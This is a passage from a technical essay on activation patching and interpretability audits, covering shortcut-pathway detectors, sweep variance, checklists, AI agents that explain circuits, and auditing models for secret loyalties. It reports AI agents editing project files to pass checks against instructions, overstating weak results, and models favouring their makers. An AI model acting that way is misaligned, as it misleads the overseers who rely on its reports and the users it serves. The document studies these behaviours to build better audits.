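Here $s$ is 1 if $d$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose a patch gives a logit difference of 5 in favour of "she", clamping reduces this to 1, and the typical difference is 4. HPC is then 1, which means that activity outside the normal range contributed as much to the logit difference as the typical total. If the unnatural part of a patch has no effect on the later layers, it doesn't affect these neurons, and HPC is 0.

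For the three visible types of pathway, HPC had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model and on both tasks. This success is partly built in. The natural range of a newly added unit is zero, so the third step switches the unit off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen identified wrong-mechanism successes. They therefore treat these results as a sanity check. Clamping does add something, though, since a simpler detector that measured how unusual the later activity was, without testing whether the answer depended on it, scored 0.57 to 0.94.

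Individual results are also unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different GPU, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report averages over many configurations, but an auditor who examines one behaviour at one place in a model may not have many to average.

### Unusual combinations of ordinary values

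HPC can fail even when every neuron stays within its natural range. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 10 on ordinary prompts and always have the same value. A patch that sets one to 10 and the other to 0 creates a combination the model never produces on those prompts, but clamping changes neither value.

A second version of HPC tries to correct such combinations. Before clamping, it projects each layer's activation onto a surface fitted to the 30 most similar natural activations with the same answer. These are the AUROC scores for in-range pathways:

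| Model | Clamping only, gender | Clamping only, verbs | Projection first, gender | Projection first, verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

Projection helps a lot in the Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector was reliably better than chance, although only 6 of the 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score. Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an open problem.

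### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models after adding the pathways. The table shows the share of DAS's successes in which visible pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference.

| Model | Gender | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

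All four models had their own mechanism for choosing a pronoun, but the added pathway was evidently easier for DAS to use. DAS mostly did not use the added pathway for verb agreement in GPT-2, probably because GPT-2 has a strong natural signal for that task. DAS used in-range pathways less, and they accounted for 6% to 38% of successes across both tasks.

Training DAS before adding the pathways didn't fully prevent the problem. Liu and Chen patched along directions learned on the unmodified models, scaling the patches by random factors between 0.2 and 4. On the gender task, visible pathways dominated 31% to 77% of the successes. So a patch along a direction learned before a shortcut was added can still trigger that shortcut by going too far.

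One way to test a DAS result is to repeat the search where it should fail. Liu and Chen did this with restricted DAS, which excluded the direction DAS had learned on the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which the activations varied most. If the genuine signal lies entirely within the excluded directions, any remaining success must come from something else.

On the gender task with visible pathways, restricted DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples on average, depending on the model and pathway. The pathways dominated 76% to 100% of these successes. But on verb agreement in the Pythia models, restricted DAS succeeded on 16% to 24% of examples, and the pathways dominated only 20% to 51% of those successes. The genuine signal probably extended beyond the excluded directions. Success with restricted DAS is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the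 original result was an illusion.

Liu and Chen also steered DAS away from the shortcut by adding a penalty to its training objective for unnatural activity in later MLP layers. On the gender task in GPT-2, the only model in which they tested the penalty, it lowered DAS's success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%, but cut the share of successes dominated by visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%. This is a good trade, and a library could offer the penalty as an option. It didn't fix restricted DAS, where the pathways still dominated 92% to 100% of the remaining successes. Penalising unnatural activity seems to help only if DAS can reach a natural mechanism.

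### How common the problem is in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also measured HPC in the four models without added pathways, this time including the IOI task for three of them. An HPC above 1 means that activity outside the normal range contributed more than a typical logit difference. For full patches, average-difference patches, DAS and DAS mixed with random directions, at most 0.8% of successful patches had an HPC above 1 in any model or task.

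Restricted DAS also looked mostly clean. When it excluded only one main direction and the direction DAS had learned, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task. None of the 2,232 successes with one main direction excluded had an HPC above 1, so the model probably represents the relevant information in many directions. Liu and Chen also tried excluding 4 and 32 main directions on some tasks.

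Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one main direction excluded, 49 of 154 restricted DAS successes on verb agreement had an HPC above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the gender task. With four excluded, the counts were 47 of 155 and 8 of 69. No such cases appeared on the IOI task. All the cases occurred at the last token in layer 20, where full patches produced none and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808 successes. They involved normally active neurons that the patch had driven outside their usual range.

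Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the right answer for an unmodified model. Clamping can also make a patch look worse than it is if later layers react to the clamped values, as they do in the self-repair that follows ablation.

Liu and Chen tested how informative the low rates elsewhere are by applying the same cutoff, an HPC above 1, to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with added pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The low rates are therefore decent evidence that standard patches on these tasks rarely rely on strong, visible pathways, but almost no evidence about whether they rely on in-range ones.

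### From planted pathways to natural ones

The planted pathways show which detectors can recognise a given kind of pathway, but not how often such pathways develop in training. Liu and Chen chose how strongly each unit affects the answer and how easily a patch can trigger it. With weaker pathways, DAS might have used the models' own mechanisms more often. The detectors' failures generalise to real models better than their successes do, because a method that misses a pathway in a controlled test gives little reason for confidence when it finds nothing in a real model.

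HPC would probably also miss the best-known natural illusion. In GPT-2, the illusory MLP direction wrote a position signal that the name mover heads normally receive from elsewhere. Those heads could then process the signal as usual, leaving no unusual activity downstream. HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it doesn't cover pathways through attention heads. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend patching to avoid illusions, so we can't infer from their low rates how common illusions are inside MLP layers. For those layers, a better test is still to compare the effect of a learned direction with that of the whole layer.

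HPC treats whatever happens on the reference prompts as natural, which creates a further problem for auditors. Suppose a model has a secret loyalty that becomes active only when a prompt mentions a certain company, and none of the reference prompts do. The neurons involved would be inactive on all of those prompts, just like Liu and Chen's planted units. If a patch then activated the loyalty, HPC could flag the result as coming from the wrong mechanism, even though the model does use that mechanism when the company is mentioned.

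## Putting the choices into defaults, checklists and AI agents

Even HPC works only as well as the reference prompts someone chose for it. Most attempts to put expertise into software likewise automate some choices and leave others to the user. There are roughly six ways to do it.

| Method | What the user gets | Choices it suits | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer options | A menu, such as pyvene's intervention types | None, though the menu shows that a choice exists | Choose |
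| Fix a default | One setting unless the user changes it | Where to patch, metric, baseline runs | Notice when the default doesn't fit the question |
| Run many settings | The spread of the results | Value, direction, metric | Supply the prompts and interpret disagreements |
| Require a checklist | Points to verify | Prompts, believability of the result | Judge each point correctly |
| Prove a guarantee | A proof for a whole range of values | Value | Choose the range |
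| Let an AI agent choose | An experiment and an explanation | Any, including the prompts | Check the agent's work |

### What defaults prevent and what they hide

Defaults make most sense where the alternative is nearly always a mistake. TransformerLens patches the residual stream one position at a time, which protects users from meaningless perfect scores. A library could also run the corrupted prompt without the patch every time and print the log probability of both answers next to the logit difference, so that users don't mistake a broken model for a half-restored one. These additions add little overhead and don't commit the user to any view of the task.

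Shared defaults also make results comparable. Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven studies used the same settings, so a faithfulness of 87% in one paper may mean something different from 87% in another.

The replacement value is harder to put into a default. In the X-Proportion model, a library that resampled by default would leave out the positional connection, and a library that used zeros would include it. Neither user would learn that the result depended on the setting. Two auditors using the same default would also agree, which looks like confirmation but may only reflect the shared setting.

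Some defaults are simply bad, like the distance threshold in reward-lens, and the people who rely on defaults are the least likely to notice.

Keeping every default doesn't guarantee a repeatable result either. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, mostly used the default settings of a popular circuit-finding library on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters. They used bootstrapping, which meant drawing 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searching for the circuit again in each one. This shows how much a result depends on which prompts were sampled. The circuits changed a lot. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers run this test routinely and report how stable their circuits are.

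A library can also omit a default and require the user to choose. TransformerLens already does this for the metric, since its patching functions won't run without one. A library could easily do the same for mean ablation by requiring the user to name the reference prompts. This would slow beginners down a little, but they would at least know that they had made a choice.

### The cost of running every setting

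If nobody can say which setting is right, software could try them all. Suppose a researcher tests a component with three replacement values (zero, mean and resampled), in two directions, with three metrics and on four sets of prompts. For zeros and means, denoising would involve ablating the key words' embeddings and then restoring the component's clean activation. This gives

$$3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 4 = 72$$

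results per component. But all three metrics use the same logits, so the researcher needs only 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 sets of runs. With 50 prompts in each set, testing all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 takes 24 × 144 × 50 = 172,800 patched runs. Resampling needs several draws to be stable. With 15 draws, as McGrath and colleagues used, the 8 resampling sets become 120, and the total rises from 24 to 136.

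That is manageable for a small model. Reading the output is harder, since 144 heads with 72 results each make 10,368 numbers.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a much larger sweep on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible accounts. The sweep varied seven choices, including the replacement value, corruption, metric and circuit-finding method, with every setting taken from a published implementation. One of the library's seven documented search methods crashed on every attempt, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

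A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "early layers, distributed" or "late layers, sparse". Mahale measured how often two combinations gave different statements. If $n_c$ of $N$ combinations give statement $c$, this flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For example, if six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late layers, 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 53%.

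| What all analysts have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Replacement value | 70.1% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Prompt template | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

A default metric would therefore help more than any other single default, but most pairs would still disagree. The replacement value and the corruption together accounted for 79% of the variation in the circuits' size, and the metric for under 1%. Someone who looked only at the circuits would therefore have standardised the replacement value or the corruption instead of the metric.

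The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour depends on many components and mainly on early layers. The second most common (28%) was that it depends on a few components and mainly on late layers. Mahale calls these contradictory, which seems too strong. A circuit restricted to ten connections might include only the last steps of a computation that a larger circuit includes in full. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the flip rate fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits. So the circuits contained information, but more than a quarter of the pairs still placed the source of the behaviour in different parts of the model.

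These results cover one task in one small model. The search methods also estimated patch effects from gradients, so approximation error probably adds to the disagreement. The percentages also depend on which combinations remained in the analysis. More than half of the 7,561 used the same metric, because the rule for choosing a circuit's size often yielded no acceptable circuit under the other three.

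### When the results disagree

Mahale proposes treating such evidence as stable enough to file only when the most common statement accounts for at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the combinations, depending on how strict the regulator is. The loosest standard would require at least 58 of the 72 results in the sweep to agree. For the IOI circuits, the most common statement accounted for 41% of the combinations.

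This rule is useful as a warning of instability but much less useful for finding out what is true. An institution could pass by fixing all seven choices, and every analyst would then file the same statement whether or not it was correct. The results are also not independent. Three metrics computed from one run count as three results, and adding more variants of zero ablation to the sweep would change the winner's share.

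A vote also discards informative disagreements. If two heads do the same job, noising results suggest that each head is unimportant, while denoising results suggest that each is important. The rule would reject this evidence, although the two sets of results together reveal the redundancy.

An auditor should therefore find out which choice the disagreement follows.

| The result changes with | Likely explanation | Next step |
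|---|---|---|
| The random sample of prompts | Too few prompts | Add prompts and report the uncertainty |
| The wording | Different circuits, or a component that responds to wording | Report each wording separately and compare with paraphrases |
| The replacement value | A signal that is the same on all reference prompts, or a disruptive replacement | Change the reference prompts |
| The direction | Components that back each other up or need each other | Ablate them together |
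| The metric | A change in the rival answer, or a broken model | Look at each answer's logit |

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* supports treating three kinds of variation differently. A better search method substantially reduced variation between random samples, but variation between phrasings arose because the model tended to use different circuits for them. Extreme scores on individual prompts were mostly harmless and came from how the score was defined.

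Two lists of components can also differ even when the underlying mechanism is the same. Mahale discusses this objection, citing *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which varied the input statistics and found structurally different circuits doing the same computation. In Mahale's own sweep, however, the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more than by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a shared mechanism doesn't explain the result.

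A few results that differ from the rest can matter to an auditor. Suppose 70 of the 72 results for a head show no effect on which company a model recommends, and two show that ablating the head removes the preference. A loyalty that appears only under certain conditions could produce this pattern, and a majority vote would miss it. Chance could also produce it, since there are 10,368 results to look through. To tell which, the auditor can repeat those two settings on new prompts and, if the effect persists, report it with the conditions under which it occurs.

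### A checklist for patching experiments

A person could work through these points with a checklist. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field needs shared auditing guidelines. They open with two peer-reviewed papers that reached opposite conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare.

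They propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticism, and gradually turn the useful points into guidelines. Software would also trace each claim back to the evidence and assumptions it depends on. Most of this is still a plan, but the paper includes some draft guidelines. The ones most relevant to patching are:

| Pitfall | Guideline |
|---|---|
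| The choice of corrupted prompt changes the outcome | Use several prompt distributions and track how the outcome varies |
| An explanation fails on broader data | Test it on counterfactual and held-out inputs |
| Researchers show only favourable cases | Use random or complete data and report failures |
| The method would find something in any model | Run it on random models or shuffled labels |
| Other components compensate for an ablation | Ablate in several combinations |

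An auditor can also check a patching study in ten steps. They first define the behaviour, collect the code and data, and inspect the prompts. They then check that the corruption looks natural and changes the behaviour, that the metric fits the hypothesis, and that the patched parts match the claim. Next, they run the clean and corrupted baselines, reproduce some of the results, and repeat them with other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts. Finally, they review the causal interpretation, including possible negative or redundant components.

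Lan and colleagues illustrate the steps with an imagined study of a model that flags signs of a heart attack in short patient descriptions. The study's prompts, corruption and baselines are sound, and its main results replicate. But it measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components that had seemed important have no effect or a negative one, and they reject the study's central claim.

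Software could do much of the middle of this list, such as running the baselines and repeating the experiment with other settings. Deciding whether a metric fits a hypothesis takes someone who understands both. A list can also mislead a user who follows it literally. Makelov and colleagues studied the position signal with pairs of sentences that both have "Mary" as the right answer. This was a good way to isolate position, but it would fail the check that the corruption changes the behaviour, because the behaviour barely changed. Conversely, their illusory MLP direction would pass the test on held-out inputs, since it worked on names and a template that were not in the DAS training data.

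Lan and colleagues expect problems like these and warn that passing a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor". They want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. They answer the objection that the field changes too fast for standards by arguing that general methods such as activation patching are unlikely to disappear. That reply is reasonable for the method but weaker for its details, since a library update quickly made part of Heimersheim and Nanda's advice outdated.

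### Proving that a circuit holds for a whole range of values

Resample ablation tests a circuit with a limited number of replacement activations. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a method that covers infinitely many. Let $x$ be a test input and $Z$ a continuous region of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. A circuit $C$ is patching-robust if

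$$\|f_C(x \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in H(Z)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the full network's output, and $f_C(x \mid \text{rest} = \alpha)$ is the output when the parts outside the circuit have activations $\alpha$. $H(Z)$ contains all the activations those parts can have on inputs from $Z$, and $\delta$ is the largest error the user will accept.

To prove this, Hadad and colleagues connect two copies of the network. The first processes an arbitrary image from the region, and the second processes $x$ but takes the activations outside the circuit from the first. A verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output, then checks that the error can never exceed $\delta$. The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the limit.

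They also ran the same search with ordinary zero and mean ablation and checked how many of the resulting circuits held across the whole region.

| Images | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Proved circuit, average size | Average time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 filters | 90 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 neurons | 12 minutes |
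| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 filters | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet (images for guiding taxiing aircraft) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 filters | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held, by construction, and were about as small as the others. So the ordinary search often picked a fragile circuit when a robust one of similar size existed.

The networks are small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions, not language models. Their proved circuits have about 5 to 66 parts, while Mahale counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, but they expect the method to extend further as verifiers improve.

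A search that removes one component at a time can keep components the circuit does not need. Suppose three components output $b$, $a$ and $a$, each either 0 or 1, and the network combines them with XOR, so the two copies of $a$ cancel and the result is $b$. Removing just one copy of $a$ breaks the circuit, so the search keeps all three components, even though the one that outputs $b$ would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search leaves no such surplus if it also certifies robustness to changes in the input, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of possible activations is itself possible. The last condition is demanding because activations that each occur naturally in a language model may never occur together.

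Even with a much faster verifier, the user would still have to choose the region. In the X-Proportion model, a proof that covered every possible string would still certify a circuit that lacks the positional connection. With such a proof, the researcher needn't worry about having tried too few replacements, but the replacements can still share the information that matters.

### AI agents that explain circuits

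An agent could make all the choices, including the region and the prompts. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent 20 prompts for a task, the list of components in the circuit, and tools for patching and for inspecting attention and intermediate predictions. The agent investigated one component at a time and used the tools about 14 times for each. They tested the agent on six circuits from published studies, ranging from 8 attention heads that complete acronyms in GPT-2 small to 64 heads that track objects in boxes in LLaMA-7B. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

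They often did, but memory could account for some of this. Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the IOI circuit, but it never mentioned recognising the task during the investigation and mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary, so a reader of its reports would have had no reason to suspect that it might have relied on memory. For the object-tracking task, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one from the task alone.

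Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent's explanations depended on its experimental results by mixing those results with scrambled ones. The explanations became much worse once scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. With less scrambling they hardly changed, either because memory filled the gaps or because the real pattern was still visible. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

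The published explanations aren't a perfect answer key either. One head in Pythia-160M is labeled a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts, it gave the previous token its highest attention only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore also tried a measure that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads within a group were more interchangeable than heads from different groups. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the human experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. On object tracking, the agent's groups (−0.13) were closer to random ones (−0.24) than to the experts' (0.17).

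Khan and colleagues avoided the memory problem by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known algorithms. The transformers have 163 components in total. The agent observes a component, proposes what it does and tests the proposal, making up to three attempts.

| Model running the agent | Correct type of component | Quality of description | Correct task | Code that ran |
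|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

There were five component types, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. Description quality ranges from 0 to 1.

A correct explanation doesn't show that the agent did the experiment, even when the agent has no answer to recall from memory. Without the testing stage, the share of correctly identified tasks fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points. Khan and colleagues also let Claude Code, a general coding agent, work on 31 of the circuits in its own way. It identified the tasks as often as their structured agent did, but it used patching or ablation in only 15 cases. In another 12 it only observed the activations, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from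 examples without loading the model.

For a 10-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, human raters judged 8 of Claude's descriptions correct, 6 of GPT-5.4's and 1 of Gemini's. Gemini had identified the most tasks on the small transformers, but on this real model it often treated a component as a cause because the component's output correlated with the answer. This common beginner's mistake was not apparent from the benchmark scores.

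Newer models show a similar weakness. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on a different task, finding the feature that best represents a concept in Gemma-2-9B. A feature is one of 131,072 directions that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned for describing a layer's activations. The agents wrote their own test sentences and saw how strongly each feature responded. Kimi K3 had the best overall score among the agents, 65.8, and Claude Opus 5 scored 65.4. Features chosen by experts scored 85.6.

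The agents were good at designing contrasts, but they sometimes submitted features despite contrary results. Claude Opus 5 rejected a supposed "cat" feature after finding that it responded even more strongly to "Copycat killer". But when looking for a Portuguese feature, it compared matching sentences in three languages and then submitted a feature that responded more to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 submitted a feature for "clinical symptoms" after dismissing its strong response to a medical history without symptoms as negligible.

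The largest gap was in steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations to make the model express the concept. The best agent scored 31.5, and the experts' features scored 57.8. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they could measure activations during the search but couldn't try steering, and some of the experts' features came from a public collection of steering examples. Scores rose with the models' general ability (rank correlation 0.80), so later models will probably do better.

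Whether more freedom helps an agent depends on the task. Haklay and colleagues found no consistent benefit over explaining everything in one pass, but *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that repeated testing improved explanations of individual features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools for accessing a model's internals, such as models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, don't give interpretability agents a clear advantage.

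### AI agents that check the work

Checking an experiment may be easier to automate than designing one. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reads an interpretability study, runs its code and works through a checklist. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. The agent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checklist items. It caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found and raised 51 that they hadn't. When it couldn't run the code, agreement fell to about 45%.

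In one project, an AI agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit. The circuit it isolated kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one, yet the report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components. The human experts criticised both studies only in general terms, while the checking agent identified the numbers that contradicted the conclusions.

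Checks like these suit software because they compare a claim with a number already in the results. The problems that only people found more often involved interpretation, such as a report attributing a score to a whole task when it came from only one part. The checklist worked poorly when the evidence was mixed, because each item allowed only a pass or a fail. Bai and colleagues have the impression that the agent finds more problems without the list, though they didn't measure this. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, so they restricted its access and recorded every change.

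## What an auditor of an agent's loyalty could rely on

A loyalty auditor wants to know whom a model serves and doesn't need to explain the whole model to find out. That question is narrower than most in interpretability and changes little between audits, so loyalty audits are one of the more promising places to replace expert judgment with software defaults.

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, give hostile states and AI company executives as examples of principals a model might secretly serve. Patching can't establish that a loyalty is secret. If a shopping agent ranks its owner's shop first and the terms of service disclose this, the agent favors its owner but isn't secretly loyal, and the auditor learns that by reading the terms.

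Some loyalties are also easier to detect than others. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider a general political bias the least worrying kind of subversion because standard evaluations detect it relatively easily. A basic backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when a trigger phrase appears. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger and works towards its principal's goals in many situations.

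Patching could test whether the principal gets special treatment. According to the forum post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a model loyal to X must represent X differently from other actors and give X's interests special status. If that is right, replacing the model's activations for X with those for a similar actor should remove the favourable treatment. But a model represents every company it knows differently from the others, so a distinct representation of X would not distinguish a loyal model from any other. A narrow loyalty might also be an association between one kind of prompt and one kind of answer, with no representation of anyone's interests.

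An auditor can measure whether a model favours its maker without using activation patching. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates. Models from every company discussed the same stories, so a story that deserves a mild answer should get one from all of them. The models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own makers than this comparison would predict. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this favouritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale where 1 means entirely favourable to the maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15. A user would not notice this in ordinary conversation, and the experiment does not show whether any developer intended it.

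### An invented shopping agent

The sellers and numbers in this example are invented. A company uses an AI agent to choose between offers, and an auditor with the agent's weights suspects that it favours a well-known seller called Norvik. Halden and Tessel are equally well-known sellers. The auditor starts with this prompt:

"Option A: kettle, $30, two-day delivery, sold by Norvik. Option B: kettle, $30, two-day delivery, sold by Halden. The better option is"

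The metric is the logit of Norvik's letter minus the logit of the other letter. The agent answers with a letter instead of a seller's name because the auditor will later patch in activations from a prompt about Tessel. If the answer were a name, heads that merely copy names would start to output "Tessel", and the auditor could mistake them for the source of the preference.

Each pair also has to appear in both orders. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large position effects that differed between models, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards options listed early. Suppose the agent prefers Norvik by 2 logits and whichever option comes first by 3. The logit difference in Norvik's favour is then 2 + 3 = 5 when Norvik comes first and 2 − 3 = −1 when it comes second. Either order alone would mislead the auditor, but averaging the two gives 2, the agent's preference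 for Norvik.

The choice of control seller is where ordinary brand knowledge most easily passes for loyalty. Here is how strongly two agents prefer each seller over Quibb, a name the auditor made up:

| Seller compared with Quibb | Ordinary agent | Loyal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Norvik | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Halden | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Tessel | 3.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who tested only Norvik against Quibb would find a strong preference in both agents. Real models also show strong brand preferences. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) offered a language model sets of ten skincare products, identical except for the brand, with one real brand and nine fictional ones. The model recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. In the invented example, the auditor should instead compare Norvik with the average of Halden and Tessel, which it leads by 0.3 in the ordinary agent and by 2.3 in the loyal one.

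The 670 trials also show why the share of choices is a poor metric here. When two offers are identical, an agent that always takes its top answer will choose Norvik every time, even if the logit difference is only 0.1 in Norvik's favor. An auditor can use the logit difference to tell such a slight preference from one that would survive a worse offer from Norvik.

The auditor can now patch, using the prompt above as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt replaces "Norvik" with "Tessel" and has the same number of tokens. If the preferences in the table subtract, the loyal agent's logit difference falls from 2.4 to 0.2 and the ordinary agent's from 0.4 to 0.2. Patching can trace the loyal agent's drop of 2.2. The ordinary agent's drop is only 0.2, and the recovery formula divides by it, so a random change of 0.1 would count as half the effect. The auditor therefore needs to find a difference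 in behaviour before patching is useful.

To find the components the preference depends on, the auditor copies activations from the Tessel prompt into the Norvik run. This removes whatever distinguishes Norvik from Tessel but keeps the information that the seller is a well-known shop. Activations from the Quibb prompt would remove that information too, so every component that helps to recognise a brand would seem to carry the loyalty. Mean ablation over prompts that all mention Norvik would preserve the preference, so the auditor would miss the components that carry it. The auditor should also copy Norvik activations into the Tessel run, in case two heads carry the preference and either is enough, since replacing only one of them in the Norvik run would then leave the preference intact.

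The auditor then repeats the experiment with each control seller in Norvik's place. With 20 controls, a seller the agent treats like the others would have the largest effect of the 21 at any one head about 5% of the time. Even in an agent with only 144 heads, as in the smallest GPT-2, Norvik would come first at about seven of them by chance. Any head the auditor finds this way therefore needs another test on new products and new wording.

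### Brand trust or service to the seller

Even a preference that passes these tests may be deserved. Perhaps the agent learned from customer reviews that Norvik is good about refunds. An auditor can still use price to measure how strong the preference is. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures the influence of marketing on shopping agents by the price premium it can offset, and the same measure works for a seller's name. If Halden charges $30 and the agent becomes indifferent when Norvik charges $31, the user loses little. If Norvik has to charge $37 before the agent becomes indifferent, the user loses much more, although the reason could still be that the agent trusts Norvik too much.

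To learn more about the agent's motive, the auditor can vary what Norvik gains. In one version of the prompt, Norvik earns a profit on the kettle. In the other, Norvik handles the order and refunds for another shop and earns nothing. An agent that favors Norvik for its service should do so in both versions, whereas an agent that serves Norvik's interests should favor it less when Norvik earns nothing.

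*LoyalLens*, a hackathon project, fits one number for how much a model favours a principal and another for how much the principal's stake in a decision affects the model's choice. Its own test models, which were supposed to be loyal, favoured the principal but weren't sensitive to its stake. So even if an agent ignores Norvik's profit, an auditor can't rule out that somebody trained it to favour Norvik.

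Patching may help more in finding out how far the preference extends. Suppose the auditor finds a few components with the kettle prompts, then tests them while the agent writes a product review or answers a complaint about Norvik. If the same components make the agent more favourable to Norvik in all three tasks, but not to Halden or Tessel, the preference extends beyond shopping. Behavioural tests alone could reveal the same pattern, but they couldn't show that one mechanism produced it.

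### The argument for defaults

Someone might argue that all this advice could go into software:

1. Every loyalty audit asks whether a model treats one principal better than comparable ones.
2. This question determines the prompts, controls, replacement value, direction and metric.
3. Software can detect the errors that remain.
4. So an auditor can rely on defaults without being an expert in patching.

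In a loyalty audit, the user's question is known in advance, so the usual objection to a default contrast, that a library can't be designed around what each user wants to find out, doesn't apply. Given the name "Norvik" and a task, a program could find sellers of similar size, match the token counts, use both orders, patch in both directions and report how Norvik ranks among the controls. Finke and Casper's design supports the idea, since the same 25 templates worked for seven companies.

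The first premise is true only in general terms, though. A loyalty to a seller affects purchases, while a loyalty to a government might appear only in policy advice. A template written for one won't detect the other, so the user or the software has to decide which of the principal's interests the model could advance. This seems manageable when the principal is known, because a language model could list a company's interests and write prompts for each.

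The word "comparable" is a bigger problem for the second premise. Suppose one company owns both Norvik and Tessel, and the agent favours everything that company owns. Tessel then fails as a control, because the agent favours both sellers equally and comparing them shows no difference. A program could look up who owns each seller, but two sellers can share a principal in many other ways. For example, the same supplier or investor might profit from both.

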